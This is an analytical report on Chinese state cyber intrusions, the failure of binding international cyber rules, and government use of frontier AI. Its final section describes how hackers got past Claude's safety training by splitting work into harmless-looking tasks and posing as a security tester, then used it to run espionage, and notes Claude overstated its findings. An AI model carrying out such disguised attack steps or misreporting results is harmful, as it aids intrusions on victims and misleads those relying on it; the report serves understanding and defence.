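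There is moderate evidence that buyers depend technically on Chinese suppliers. Geedge works with a Chinese research laboratory, so its customers benefit from continuing research that they could not easily do themselves. A government that needs Huawei's engineers to operate its system also cannot easily dismiss them. But Pakistan changed suppliers, and Feldstein found that most governments, especially rich ones, deliberately avoid relying on a single supplier. Saudi Arabia, for example, has bought from Chinese, British and Japanese firms. It is less certain whether Beijing can turn dependence into political pressure. Greitens mentioned new means of coercion to the commission only as a possibility.

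The claim of covert access has the weakest evidence. In early 2020, American officials said Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through access points intended for the police. Huawei denied it, and Greitens noted that year that the United States had not published evidence of whether or how often this had happened. A 2017 Chinese law would oblige the company to hand over data it held if the government asked, which makes access possible but does not prove it occurred. The most specific allegation, the African Union case, rests largely on anonymous sources.

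A well-hidden weakness in Chinese equipment could go unproven for decades, as the rigging of Crypto AG's machines did, so a lack of proof is only limited reassurance. But buying from other suppliers would not keep China out, because Chinese hackers have also broken into networks built with Western equipment.

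## Chinese intrusions, from theft of data to footholds in foreign infrastructure

In 2015 American officials and security companies saw China's hackers mainly as thieves who had spent years copying designs, business plans and government files. Few people outside government had accused them of preparing to shut down a power station or a water supply, but by 2026 that accusation was routine.

### Theft on a large scale

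*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, describes a Chinese group whose intrusions the company had tracked over seven years. The group had broken into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries and taken hundreds of terabytes of data, including blueprints, manufacturing processes, price lists and executives' emails. One victim lost 6.5 terabytes in ten months. In the 91 cases Mandiant could measure, the intruders kept their access for 356 days on average, and the longest intrusion lasted almost five years.

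Mandiant concluded that the group was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose main building is in Shanghai's Pudong district. In 97 per cent of the 1,905 logins Mandiant observed to the group's servers, the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China. The only alternative Mandiant admitted, which it thought unlikely, was that a different well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. China's foreign ministry called Mandiant's report "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US security firm accuses Chinese military unit of cyber espionage*.

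In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit with stealing secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel, partly to help Chinese state-owned competitors. No court has tried them. Clapper said the United States did not commit this kind of theft. Xi Jinping did not promise to stop it until September 2015, in an agreement with Obama.

The largest known theft of American personnel files came to light that summer. Intruders had taken the records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They had also copied background investigations covering 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Applicants for secret work have to describe their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and mental health, so the files could help a foreign intelligence service choose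 people to recruit or blackmail. Clapper called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration never formally accused it, and Chinese state media blamed criminals. Attorney General William Barr formally accused China in 2020.

Chinese intrusions already had aims beyond theft in the early 2010s. In July 2021 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, disclosed that Chinese state hackers had targeted 23 American pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013 and had broken into at least 13. The agencies concluded that the hackers had wanted to be able to damage the pipelines or disrupt their operation.

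### The 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix is available or sharing it with foreigners other than the product's maker. The Chinese government therefore learns of many flaws while users are still exposed.

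*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, found that the industry ministry shares the reports with China's computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule helped to explain why Chinese state groups were using more zero-days.

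The ministry has enforced the rule's priorities. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used in millions of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

The passage of software flaws from companies to China's intelligence service is well documented, but their use for hacking is an inference. Nobody has publicly traced a flaw from the ministry's database to a particular intrusion, and China's many skilled researchers could account for some of the increase in zero-days. Unlike the American review process, which covers flaws that agencies find or buy, China's rule obliges private companies, including foreign ones that sell there, to report flaws to the government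 that they would otherwise simply have fixed.

### Volt Typhoon

Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon predict in *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (Statecraft & Strategy, 2026) that historians will treat May 2023 as the moment when the US government sounded the alarm about Chinese hacking. On 24 May that year, Microsoft (2023) reported that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The Five Eyes governments issued a joint warning the same day.

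The group usually got in through a firewall, router or similar device exposed to the internet. It then looked for an administrator's password and used that to reach the domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. The intruders used Windows' own tools to copy that server's database, which holds every user's password in scrambled form. They could then work out the passwords on their own computers and log in later as employees.

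The intruders used programs already on the victims' machines, a technique security specialists call "living off the land". They rarely installed malicious software, so antivirus programs had little to detect. They deleted selected log entries and sent their traffic through hacked routers in homes and small offices. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours.

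In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported signs that Volt Typhoon had been inside some networks for at least five years, in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Microsoft had thought the group had been active only since mid-2021. Most of the victims the agencies had confirmed were in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were small organisations that served larger ones or important places.

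Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Nine months later, the three agencies had "high confidence" that it was positioning itself in office networks so that it could move from there to the equipment that runs physical processes.

Their two main reasons were that victims such as water companies were unlikely targets for ordinary spying, and that after stealing passwords the intruders did little except explore the network and make sure they could return. At one organisation the intruders probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. They also looked for ways into industrial equipment, sometimes by trying the manufacturers' default passwords. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second.

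This is good evidence of prepositioning, although much of it comes from investigations that outsiders cannot inspect. The other Five Eyes countries co-signed the advisory, but the American agencies made the high-confidence judgment. Canada thought the direct threat to its infrastructure was probably lower, while Australia and New Zealand said only that theirs could be vulnerable.

The link to Taiwan requires a further inference, because the advisory refers only to "a major crisis or conflict". But Guam has large American air and naval bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan, and no other cause of war between the US and China is more obvious. The Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that American intelligence agencies believe a main aim of such intrusions is to hamper a response to an attack on Taiwan. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber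 and Shelley, 2026), a study for a European research group, also describes Volt Typhoon as an espionage campaign that analysts believe was preparing for a conflict over Taiwan.

There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has used its access to interrupt a service. Russia cut off electricity to Ukrainian cities, but China appears to have kept its access in reserve. This may be restraint, or China may have intended the access for a war over Taiwan and not yet had occasion to use it.

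### Takedowns and the Silent Train network

Defenders could try to disrupt the intrusions by going after the hacked routers. In December 2023 Lumen (2023), an American telecommunications company, described KV-botnet, a network of hacked routers that had been running since the beginning of 2022 and that Volt Typhoon had used against targets including infrastructure companies in Guam. Lumen blocked traffic to the servers that controlled the network. That month, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malicious code from hundreds of routers in the United States. Many of these were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates, and their owners did not know that China was using them.

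The group recovered and quickly set up new servers, as Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reported. By September 2024, researchers saw it moving traffic through hacked routers in New Caledonia. It had also been building a much better network since about November 2023, before the FBI acted. Lumen described this network on 28 October 2026 and named it Silent Train.

Silent Train was hard to find because its routes kept changing. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* explains that each session began on a rented server outside the United States, passed through hacked devices abroad and exited through at least one hacked device in the United States. The connection looked to the victim like ordinary American traffic. Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, said the operators could rebuild a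 chain of relays in less than two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Sessions averaged about four hours, and the operators removed their tools from the disposable relays afterwards. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* reports that from early 2025 they kept hacked business equipment in the network for one to three months at a time.

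The group used Silent Train for its most sensitive break-ins. It often attacked the software that administrators use to manage many computers or network devices from one place, so a single intrusion could give it control of them all. Lumen confirmed that the group had used zero-days in four such products and suspected it had done so in a fifth. This capability was more exclusive than the one Microsoft had described in 2023, which relied heavily on stolen passwords and Windows' own tools.

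Over three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, government bodies, defence contractors, universities with military ties, and water, energy and aviation organisations. Volt Typhoon most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which have bases and networks that support American forces in the Pacific. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also cites unnamed sources who said Energy Department facilities and utilities had been affected.

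Lumen carries a large share of internet traffic, so it could see connections that individual victims could not. Researchers at Cisco also found a group using much of the same infrastructure to break into Cisco's network controllers, which supports Lumen's account. But Horka warned that the findings were not "a complete census" of Volt Typhoon's activity. The operators also used Silent Train to steal data, which makes it harder to tell preparation for sabotage from spying.

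Officials have not always distinguished stealing data from gaining footholds in infrastructure. In October 2026 agencies from seven countries accused Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company, of helping state hackers. Their summary in the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) describes the theft of emails and passwords. But ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026) reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it at a "time of their choosing". That may be true of China's hackers in general, but it goes further than the summary's account of this campaign.

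Private contractors also make it harder for Beijing to keep its capabilities exclusive, because they may also supply them to others. American agencies tie the hacking group QTFY to a company in Nanjing that does business with units of the Ministry of State Security. According to Hale (2026), in *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure*, the group's members also bought and sold hacking tools and access to victims' networks through freelance brokers. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that the group used zero-days to enter three of the Energy Department's national laboratories in September 2024. American officials seized the group's internet domains in August 2026.

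Data theft has continued throughout, in one 2025 campaign with an AI system doing most of the work, according to its developer, Anthropic.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

The most damaging known espionage of these years was against telephone companies. In the autumn of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of companies including AT&T and Verizon. The White House had counted nine American companies as victims by the end of the year. The intruders obtained data about the calls and messages of more than a million mobile users, according to *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841*, an analysis by the security company Silent Push. They also listened to some calls. Their targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for president and vice-president.

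The group also reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can give the government a suspect's calls when a court orders it. The equipment has to pick out one person's communications without that person noticing, which is also useful to a foreign spy. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information subject to American court orders. The *New York Times*, citing officials, reported that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers under surveillance. Beijing could use such a list to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

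Other intruders had already used a wiretap system in this way in 2004 and 2005, when they switched on interception functions in the Ericsson exchanges of Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the software needed to manage those functions. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, and in 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official, but no trial has settled who was responsible.

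Juniper's firewalls had a similar history. The NSA had probably designed a weakness in their encryption, and an intruder turned it to its own use. In all three cases, a government had wanted a way to read private messages, and someone else found it. American officials partly acknowledged this risk in December 2024, when they advised people to use encrypted messaging apps. The FBI had complained for years that such apps kept it from reading suspects' messages.

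FBI official Michael Machtinger said in February 2026 that Salt Typhoon had relied on basic weaknesses rather than zero-days, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). He estimated that its intrusions had affected more than 80 countries, called its collection "indiscriminate", and said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing".

The attribution to China is fairly strong. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries, including Germany, Japan and Finland, linked the intrusions to three Chinese companies that they said supplied the PLA and the Ministry of State Security. Eight of the countries are outside the Five Eyes, and some may have investigated victims in their own territory. China denied involvement.

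### Rehearsals on copies of foreign networks

Nearly everything outsiders know about Chinese hacking comes from its victims and their governments. In February 2026, The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* described a rare exception, a leak of files about Expedition Cloud, a training platform built by the Chinese company CyberPeace. Malware had infected one developer's computer, and the files ended up on an unprotected server, mixed with his family's personal documents.

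According to the files, the platform lets hackers practise on copies of real networks belonging to China's "main operational opponents" around the South China Sea and in Indochina. The networks to be copied include power, transport and smart home networks. A reconnaissance group first maps the network, then an attack group plans a route and carries out the operation, with nobody playing the defender. The platform records every step so analysts can replay an exercise and compare teams.

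The experts The Record consulted were highly confident that the files were genuine, because they contain source code, corrections and work reports that would be hard to fake. The files do not identify the customer, but Cary, one of the experts, had no doubt that it was part of the Chinese state. "We don't see the purchase order, but we see what they built," he told The Record. China's embassy in London did not answer questions about the leak.

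The files prove that a Chinese company built a place to rehearse attacks, but not that anyone has carried one out. Other countries rehearse too. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges like Iran's. Still, the leak makes the American reading of Volt Typhoon more plausible, because a hacker who has mapped a network could practise on a copy and return months later. It also suggests that smaller countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines have as much reason to worry as the United States, because they could not threaten China's power grid in return.

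### Denials, a hint in Geneva and accusations against the NSA

The Chinese government says that it opposes hacking and fights it according to law. In three reports in 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the connection to China to win money from Congress. This does not fit the published evidence, because ransomware gangs make money by locking files or threatening to publish them, and the intruders had spent years inside networks without demanding anything.

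Chinese officials may have been more candid in private. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that American and Chinese officials had discussed the intrusions in Geneva the previous December. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The newspaper's sources described his remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans in the room took them as an acknowledgement and a warning. If the account is accurate, this is the closest China has come to an admission, and the best evidence for the Taiwan explanation. But the account relies on unnamed sources from the American side, and China has not confirmed it.

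China accuses the United States of the same conduct. In September 2022 the virus centre and Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, said that the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. As evidence, they cited tools that matched the NSA's and intruders who worked during American office hours. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA employees and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent more than two years spying on the National Time Service Center, which provides the official time to China's power, transport and financial systems. The ministry said the intruders could have prepared to disrupt those systems.

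The university case is believable. The Snowden files show that the NSA broke into Huawei's servers, and a university with military laboratories is an ordinary target for an intelligence agency. The matching tools are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Shadow Brokers had published many of the NSA's tools by 2017. No independent investigator has been able to confirm the other two accusations, and China has a clear interest in answering charges about Volt Typhoon with similar ones.

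The claim that the United States plants code in foreign infrastructure for possible later use is also plausible. In June 2019 current and former American officials told the *New York Times* that Cyber Command had placed potentially disruptive code inside Russia's power grid. Trump called the story untrue, but National Security Council officials had told the newspaper beforehand that they had no national security concerns about publishing it.

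## Why no binding limits were agreed, 1998 to 2026

China and the United States accuse each other of breaking into civilian networks to prepare for sabotage, but no treaty specifically forbids either from doing so. Russia first asked the UN to take up the military use of computers in 1998. Since then, states have agreed on eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum for discussing them. These talks have barely addressed signals intelligence, and attempts to limit it elsewhere have achieved even less.

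### The voluntary norms of 2015

On 23 September 1998 Igor Ivanov, Russia's foreign minister, asked the UN secretary-general to circulate a draft resolution on information technology and international security. Russia hoped it would lead to a treaty and most feared "information weapons", according to Cristiano and Broeders (2020), in *Cyber Norms and the United Nations*. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December, but the text only invited members to submit their views. Maurer (2011) shows that it already combined two agendas by referring to military uses, as Russia wanted, and to crime and terrorism, as the United States wanted.

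Russia brought the resolution back every year, and from 2005 to 2008 the United States cast the only vote against it. Richard Clarke, who coordinated cybersecurity at the White House until 2003, wrote in 2010 that he had rejected the Russian proposal. He said the United States was blocking arms control in cyberspace "almost single-handedly". Also in 2010, the United States co-sponsored the resolution for the first time, though it still considered a treaty premature.

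Small groups of government experts did most of the negotiating. They met in private and could publish a report only if every member agreed. The first group failed in 2005. Later groups produced reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021 (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The 2013 report affirmed that international law applied to cyberspace, and the 2015 report added the eleven norms.

One of these norms, which ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019) quotes in full, covers critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Under it, a state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages such infrastructure or disrupts its service to the public. A government that considers its operation lawful can therefore claim to respect the norm. The summary at the front of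 the experts' report, UN (2015), omits the condition about international law, which makes the norm sound stricter than it is.

The norm also does not mention spying or prepositioning. Meyer counts malware in other countries' power grids and water systems as evidence that states often ignore the norms. That is a fair reading of the norms' purpose, but an intruder who waits inside a network has not yet damaged or disrupted anything. Compliance is in any case voluntary, at each state's "sole discretion", as ICT4Peace (2019) explained in a commentary on the 2015 report.

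*The 2015 GGE Report*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, counted the infrastructure norm as a success for the American diplomats who had promoted it. On 23 December 2015, the day hackers first caused a blackout in Ukraine, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the UN experts' report.

### Rival processes and a permanent forum

The next group of experts broke up in June 2017 without a report. Its draft dealt with how a state could lawfully respond to a cyberattack, covering self-defence, the laws of war, and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may use to make the offender stop). Cuba's expert objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Michele Markoff, the American expert, replied that some governments seemed to think they could act there without limits. Russia and China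 reportedly shared Cuba's objections.

In 2018 the General Assembly set up two competing processes. Russia proposed a working group open to every member state, and the United States proposed another small group of experts. FCW's *U.S., Russia jockey to shape new global cyber norms* (2018) reports that each called the other's text unacceptable or self-serving. Iran voted for the Russian text and against the American one, and accused the United States and Israel of attacking its infrastructure. The Russian resolution passed by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12. The Assembly has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both, evidently because they wanted talks more than they wanted either side to win.

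Both groups reached agreement in 2021 and endorsed the 2015 norms. A second working group ended in July 2025 by creating the Global Mechanism, the UN's first permanent body for these talks. It meets every year, with a review conference provisionally due in 2031. Meyer's organisation, ICT4Peace, wanted states to review one another's conduct, as they do on human rights, but the mechanism began without such a procedure. It decides by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a British rights group, warned that this could slow the mechanism down if members take consensus to mean unanimity.

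At the first full session, in July 2026, Russia and several other states wanted any new rules to be legally binding. Most Western states, led by the United States, wanted them to be voluntary, as the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). Russia also kept out many of the people who could have checked governments' claims. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that member states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, including security companies and universities. One state's objection was enough to block an organisation, and Russia objected to 43 of those 50. *Kommersant* also reported that European states had rejected some Russian organisations.

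The dispute continued in October in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where Russia submitted a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the mechanism from outside because it could not do so from within. Russia called the accusations unfounded and its text neutral. The mechanism scheduled its first working meetings on particular topics for 7 to 11 December. *GM summaries*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists Australia and Egypt as joint leaders of the group on threats to critical infrastructure.

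### Privacy across borders

After Snowden's disclosures, Brazil and Germany tried to apply human-rights law to foreign surveillance. Their draft General Assembly resolution of November 2013 expressed concern about human-rights violations that might result from surveillance, including surveillance abroad. *Foreign Policy* then published an American negotiating paper listing the changes Washington wanted. The main one was to remove any suggestion that privacy obligations applied abroad. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also pressed for weaker language.

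The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 18 December 2013. The final text still mentioned surveillance abroad, but expressed concern about its "negative impact" on human rights instead of calling it a possible violation. It asked states to review their practices and created no new obligation. A paragraph of the experts' 2015 norms, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), refers to the resolution but says only that states should respect it.

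The American objection rested on a reading of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992. The treaty forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and requires each member to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Since 1995 the US government has argued that a person must meet both conditions, which excludes nearly every foreigner whose messages the NSA intercepts abroad. Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, concluded in an internal memo in 2010 that this reading was wrong, but the administration repeated it in March 2014 to the UN committee that monitors the treaty. The committee disagreed and told the United States to make its surveillance respect privacy at home and abroad, but could not enforce this.

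Germany also sought protection for itself. In August 2013, a few weeks before a national election, Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, said the Americans had offered an agreement not to spy on each other. Emails that German news organisations published in 2015 suggest that the White House had never made a firm offer. The talks failed in early 2014. American officials feared that other allies would ask for the same terms, according to the *New York Times*. That May, Obama said the United States had no blanket no-spy agreement with any country. This was consistent with the leaked NSA directive on the Five Eyes, which still allowed each partner to make exceptions.

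### The Obama–Xi agreement

The United States did make a written agreement on cyber espionage with China, its main rival. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to sanction foreign hackers and the companies that profited from their thefts. At the end of August, shortly before Xi's state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that Obama's officials were preparing to use this power against Chinese firms. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate, and the two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September.

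In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to cooperate on cybercrime investigations and hold regular talks. The agreement still allowed each government to spy on the other's officials and armed forces. China could still steal personnel files like those it was suspected of taking that year, or copy the design of a fighter aircraft for its own military. The agreement also did not cover prepositioning, which means gaining access to a network in order to disrupt it later. The United States already denied stealing for its companies, so by its own account it did not have to give up any existing practice.

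In June 2016 the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, published *Redline Drawn*, a study of 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of intrusions per month had fallen from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But some Chinese groups were still breaking into companies. CrowdStrike, another security company, had reported attempts to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical firms within three weeks of the agreement.

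Much of the fall came too early for the agreement to have caused it. FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, after Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 and around the time of the American charges against the unit's officers. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, which would have made it riskier for military hackers to steal for companies on the side. Some work may have moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding. If so, part of the fall came from missed intrusions rather than less theft, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw.

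By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. Rob Joyce of the NSA said in November that Chinese activity was well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing from dozens of companies, partly through firms that managed their clients' computers. Britain joined the United States in accusing China of breaking its commitments. China denied it. The United States and China were by then in a trade war, so the threat of economic punishment could deter Beijing less than it had in 2015.

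The threat of sanctions probably helped to produce the agreement, which probably reinforced a change already under way. It is the best example of great powers accepting a specific limit on cyber espionage. The victims could investigate their own networks without inspecting China's, and Washington had a credible way to punish violations. A small country that suspected the NSA of reading its ministers' messages had neither advantage.

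### Crime treaties and export controls

Russia had more success with a treaty on cybercrime. It had refused to join the Budapest Convention of 2001, a European treaty open to other countries, because it objected to foreign police searching computers inside its borders. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 for a Russian proposal to draft a new convention. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

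The convention requires members to make hacking a crime and to share electronic evidence, but it does not limit what a government's own intelligence agencies may do. It could even increase surveillance, because members must empower their police to intercept communications in criminal cases. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* points out that the convention also works poorly against hackers whose own government protects them, because it depends on voluntary cooperation. For example, prosecuting the accused officers of Unit 74455 would require Russia's help.

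Governments have also tried to control the trade in hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. In December 2013 it added systems for operating "intrusion software" and for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic to its control list. Members write and enforce their own rules, so one may grant a licence that another would refuse. Security researchers complained that the first wording could stop them from sharing information about software flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017.

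These controls apply to sales abroad, not to what an agency builds or buys at home. They also leave out important sellers. China is not a member, so the arrangement does not restrict Geedge's exports of censorship equipment. Israel is not a member either. It has adopted similar controls but decides for itself which spyware to license.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to reduce the misuse of commercial spyware and hacking services. In April 2025 an initial group of 21 governments endorsed a voluntary code on how states should regulate these products, buy them and supervise their use. The code could protect a journalist whose government rents spyware from a private firm. But it covers only commercial tools, and the most exclusive capabilities are usually ones an agency has developed itself, so a country could follow the whole code and still tap undersea cables.

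### Four explanations

American diplomats said a new treaty was unnecessary because existing law was sufficient. One of them, quoted by Maurer, argued that the laws for ordinary weapons should also apply in cyberspace. This is a serious argument, since a new treaty might suggest that the old rules had never applied to computers. But although governments agreed in 2013 that existing law applied, they failed in 2017 to agree on how, and Meyer says they still have not. The argument is even weaker for surveillance, since no general treaty bans peacetime espionage.

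Disagreement about what the threat was explains much more about why a UN treaty failed. Western governments mainly worried about attacks on computers and networks. Russia and China also wanted protection against information that could weaken their governments. In 2011 they proposed a code of conduct under which states would help suppress material that undermined another country's political stability. American officials saw such proposals as an attempt to restrict political speech. In July 2026, *Kommersant* reported that Russia's delegate was still warning about the use of technology to interfere in countries' internal affairs. Western states therefore had good reason to reject Russia's treaty even if they were willing to limit their own cyberattacks.

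This disagreement does not explain everything. In 2015 both sides accepted the same sentence on critical infrastructure, and they could have tried to make that sentence alone binding. The disagreement also does not explain why the United States refused Germany, an ally that did not want to censor anyone.

Limits on hacking tools are also harder to verify than limits on missiles, because a government can keep the tools on an ordinary laptop and deny having them. Maurer records that the United States also worried that Russia and China could evade a treaty by using third parties. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban on possessing such tools would work, but they are weaker objections to a ban on using them against a power station. Investigators can sometimes trace such an attack, though not always to a particular government. States had also agreed to a ban without inspections before, in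 the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war. A binding rule against attacking infrastructure would have been no harder to verify than the voluntary one that governments accepted.

The wish to protect an advantage fits more of the evidence than any other explanation. It fits Clarke's admission, the lone American votes, the effort to weaken the privacy resolution, the refusal to promise Germany anything, and the agreement with China, which banned only what the United States said it did not do. Russia's long campaign for a treaty need not contradict this explanation, even though Russia had powerful hackers too. According to Maurer, many observers thought in the early years that Russia mainly wanted to restrain American superiority. Its proposals would also have limited the online speech it feared most. Russia's attacks on Ukraine give little reason to think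 it would have kept a promise not to attack power grids.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that in November 2025 the UN disarmament committee approved, by large majorities, two resolutions calling for more international scrutiny of the risks of military AI. The United States and Russia opposed both. The difficulty of verifying a treaty does not explain their opposition, because neither resolution was binding, and the two countries had seldom agreed on what the threat was. Both had a large stake in military technology, though each may also have had its own objections to the wording. In October 2026 the United States told the same committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence.

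## How governments have used frontier AI systems that others could not get

By the time of that debate, state hackers had been using frontier AI for at least a year. In the first case described in detail, a Chinese group used an American commercial product. In 2026 the main user was the US government, which had models that only a few dozen organisations could get. Much of what is known about this comes from unnamed sources.

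### A Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that in mid-September it had detected hackers using its AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations. Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. According to the report, they attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

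The hackers chose the targets and connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software. To get round its safety training, they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers stepped in at four to six points in each operation, for example to approve moving from scanning a network to breaking in.

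Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company had not published the internet addresses or other traces that would let outsiders look for the same intruders, and it gave no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told *Ars Technica* that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its product look powerful, but it was also admitting that its safeguards had failed, and it had records of the hackers' requests. Its description of how they used Claude is therefore credible, but Anthropic's word is the only support for the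 percentage and the attribution.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the hacking group got access anyway. Because Claude ran on systems Anthropic could monitor, the company was able to close the group's accounts and warn victims, and so acted as an outside check on a foreign government.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had less control over its own government. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company with permission to put its models on classified American networks. The Pentagon agreed in the contract not to use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

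In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to renegotiate so that it could use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and gave most of them six months. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for firms it suspected of ties to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work.

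Fried gives a reasonable version of the Pentagon's case. An army cannot easily rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product in a crisis because the two disagree about what their contract means. Terms such as "autonomous weapon" are also open to interpretation, and elected leaders have a better claim to interpret them than a company does. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department already had adequate policies on AI and autonomous weapons, and that the quarrel had more to do with personalities and politics.

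Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with the technology. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* explains that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. An AI system can combine millions of these records into a picture of each person's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore still have allowed much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

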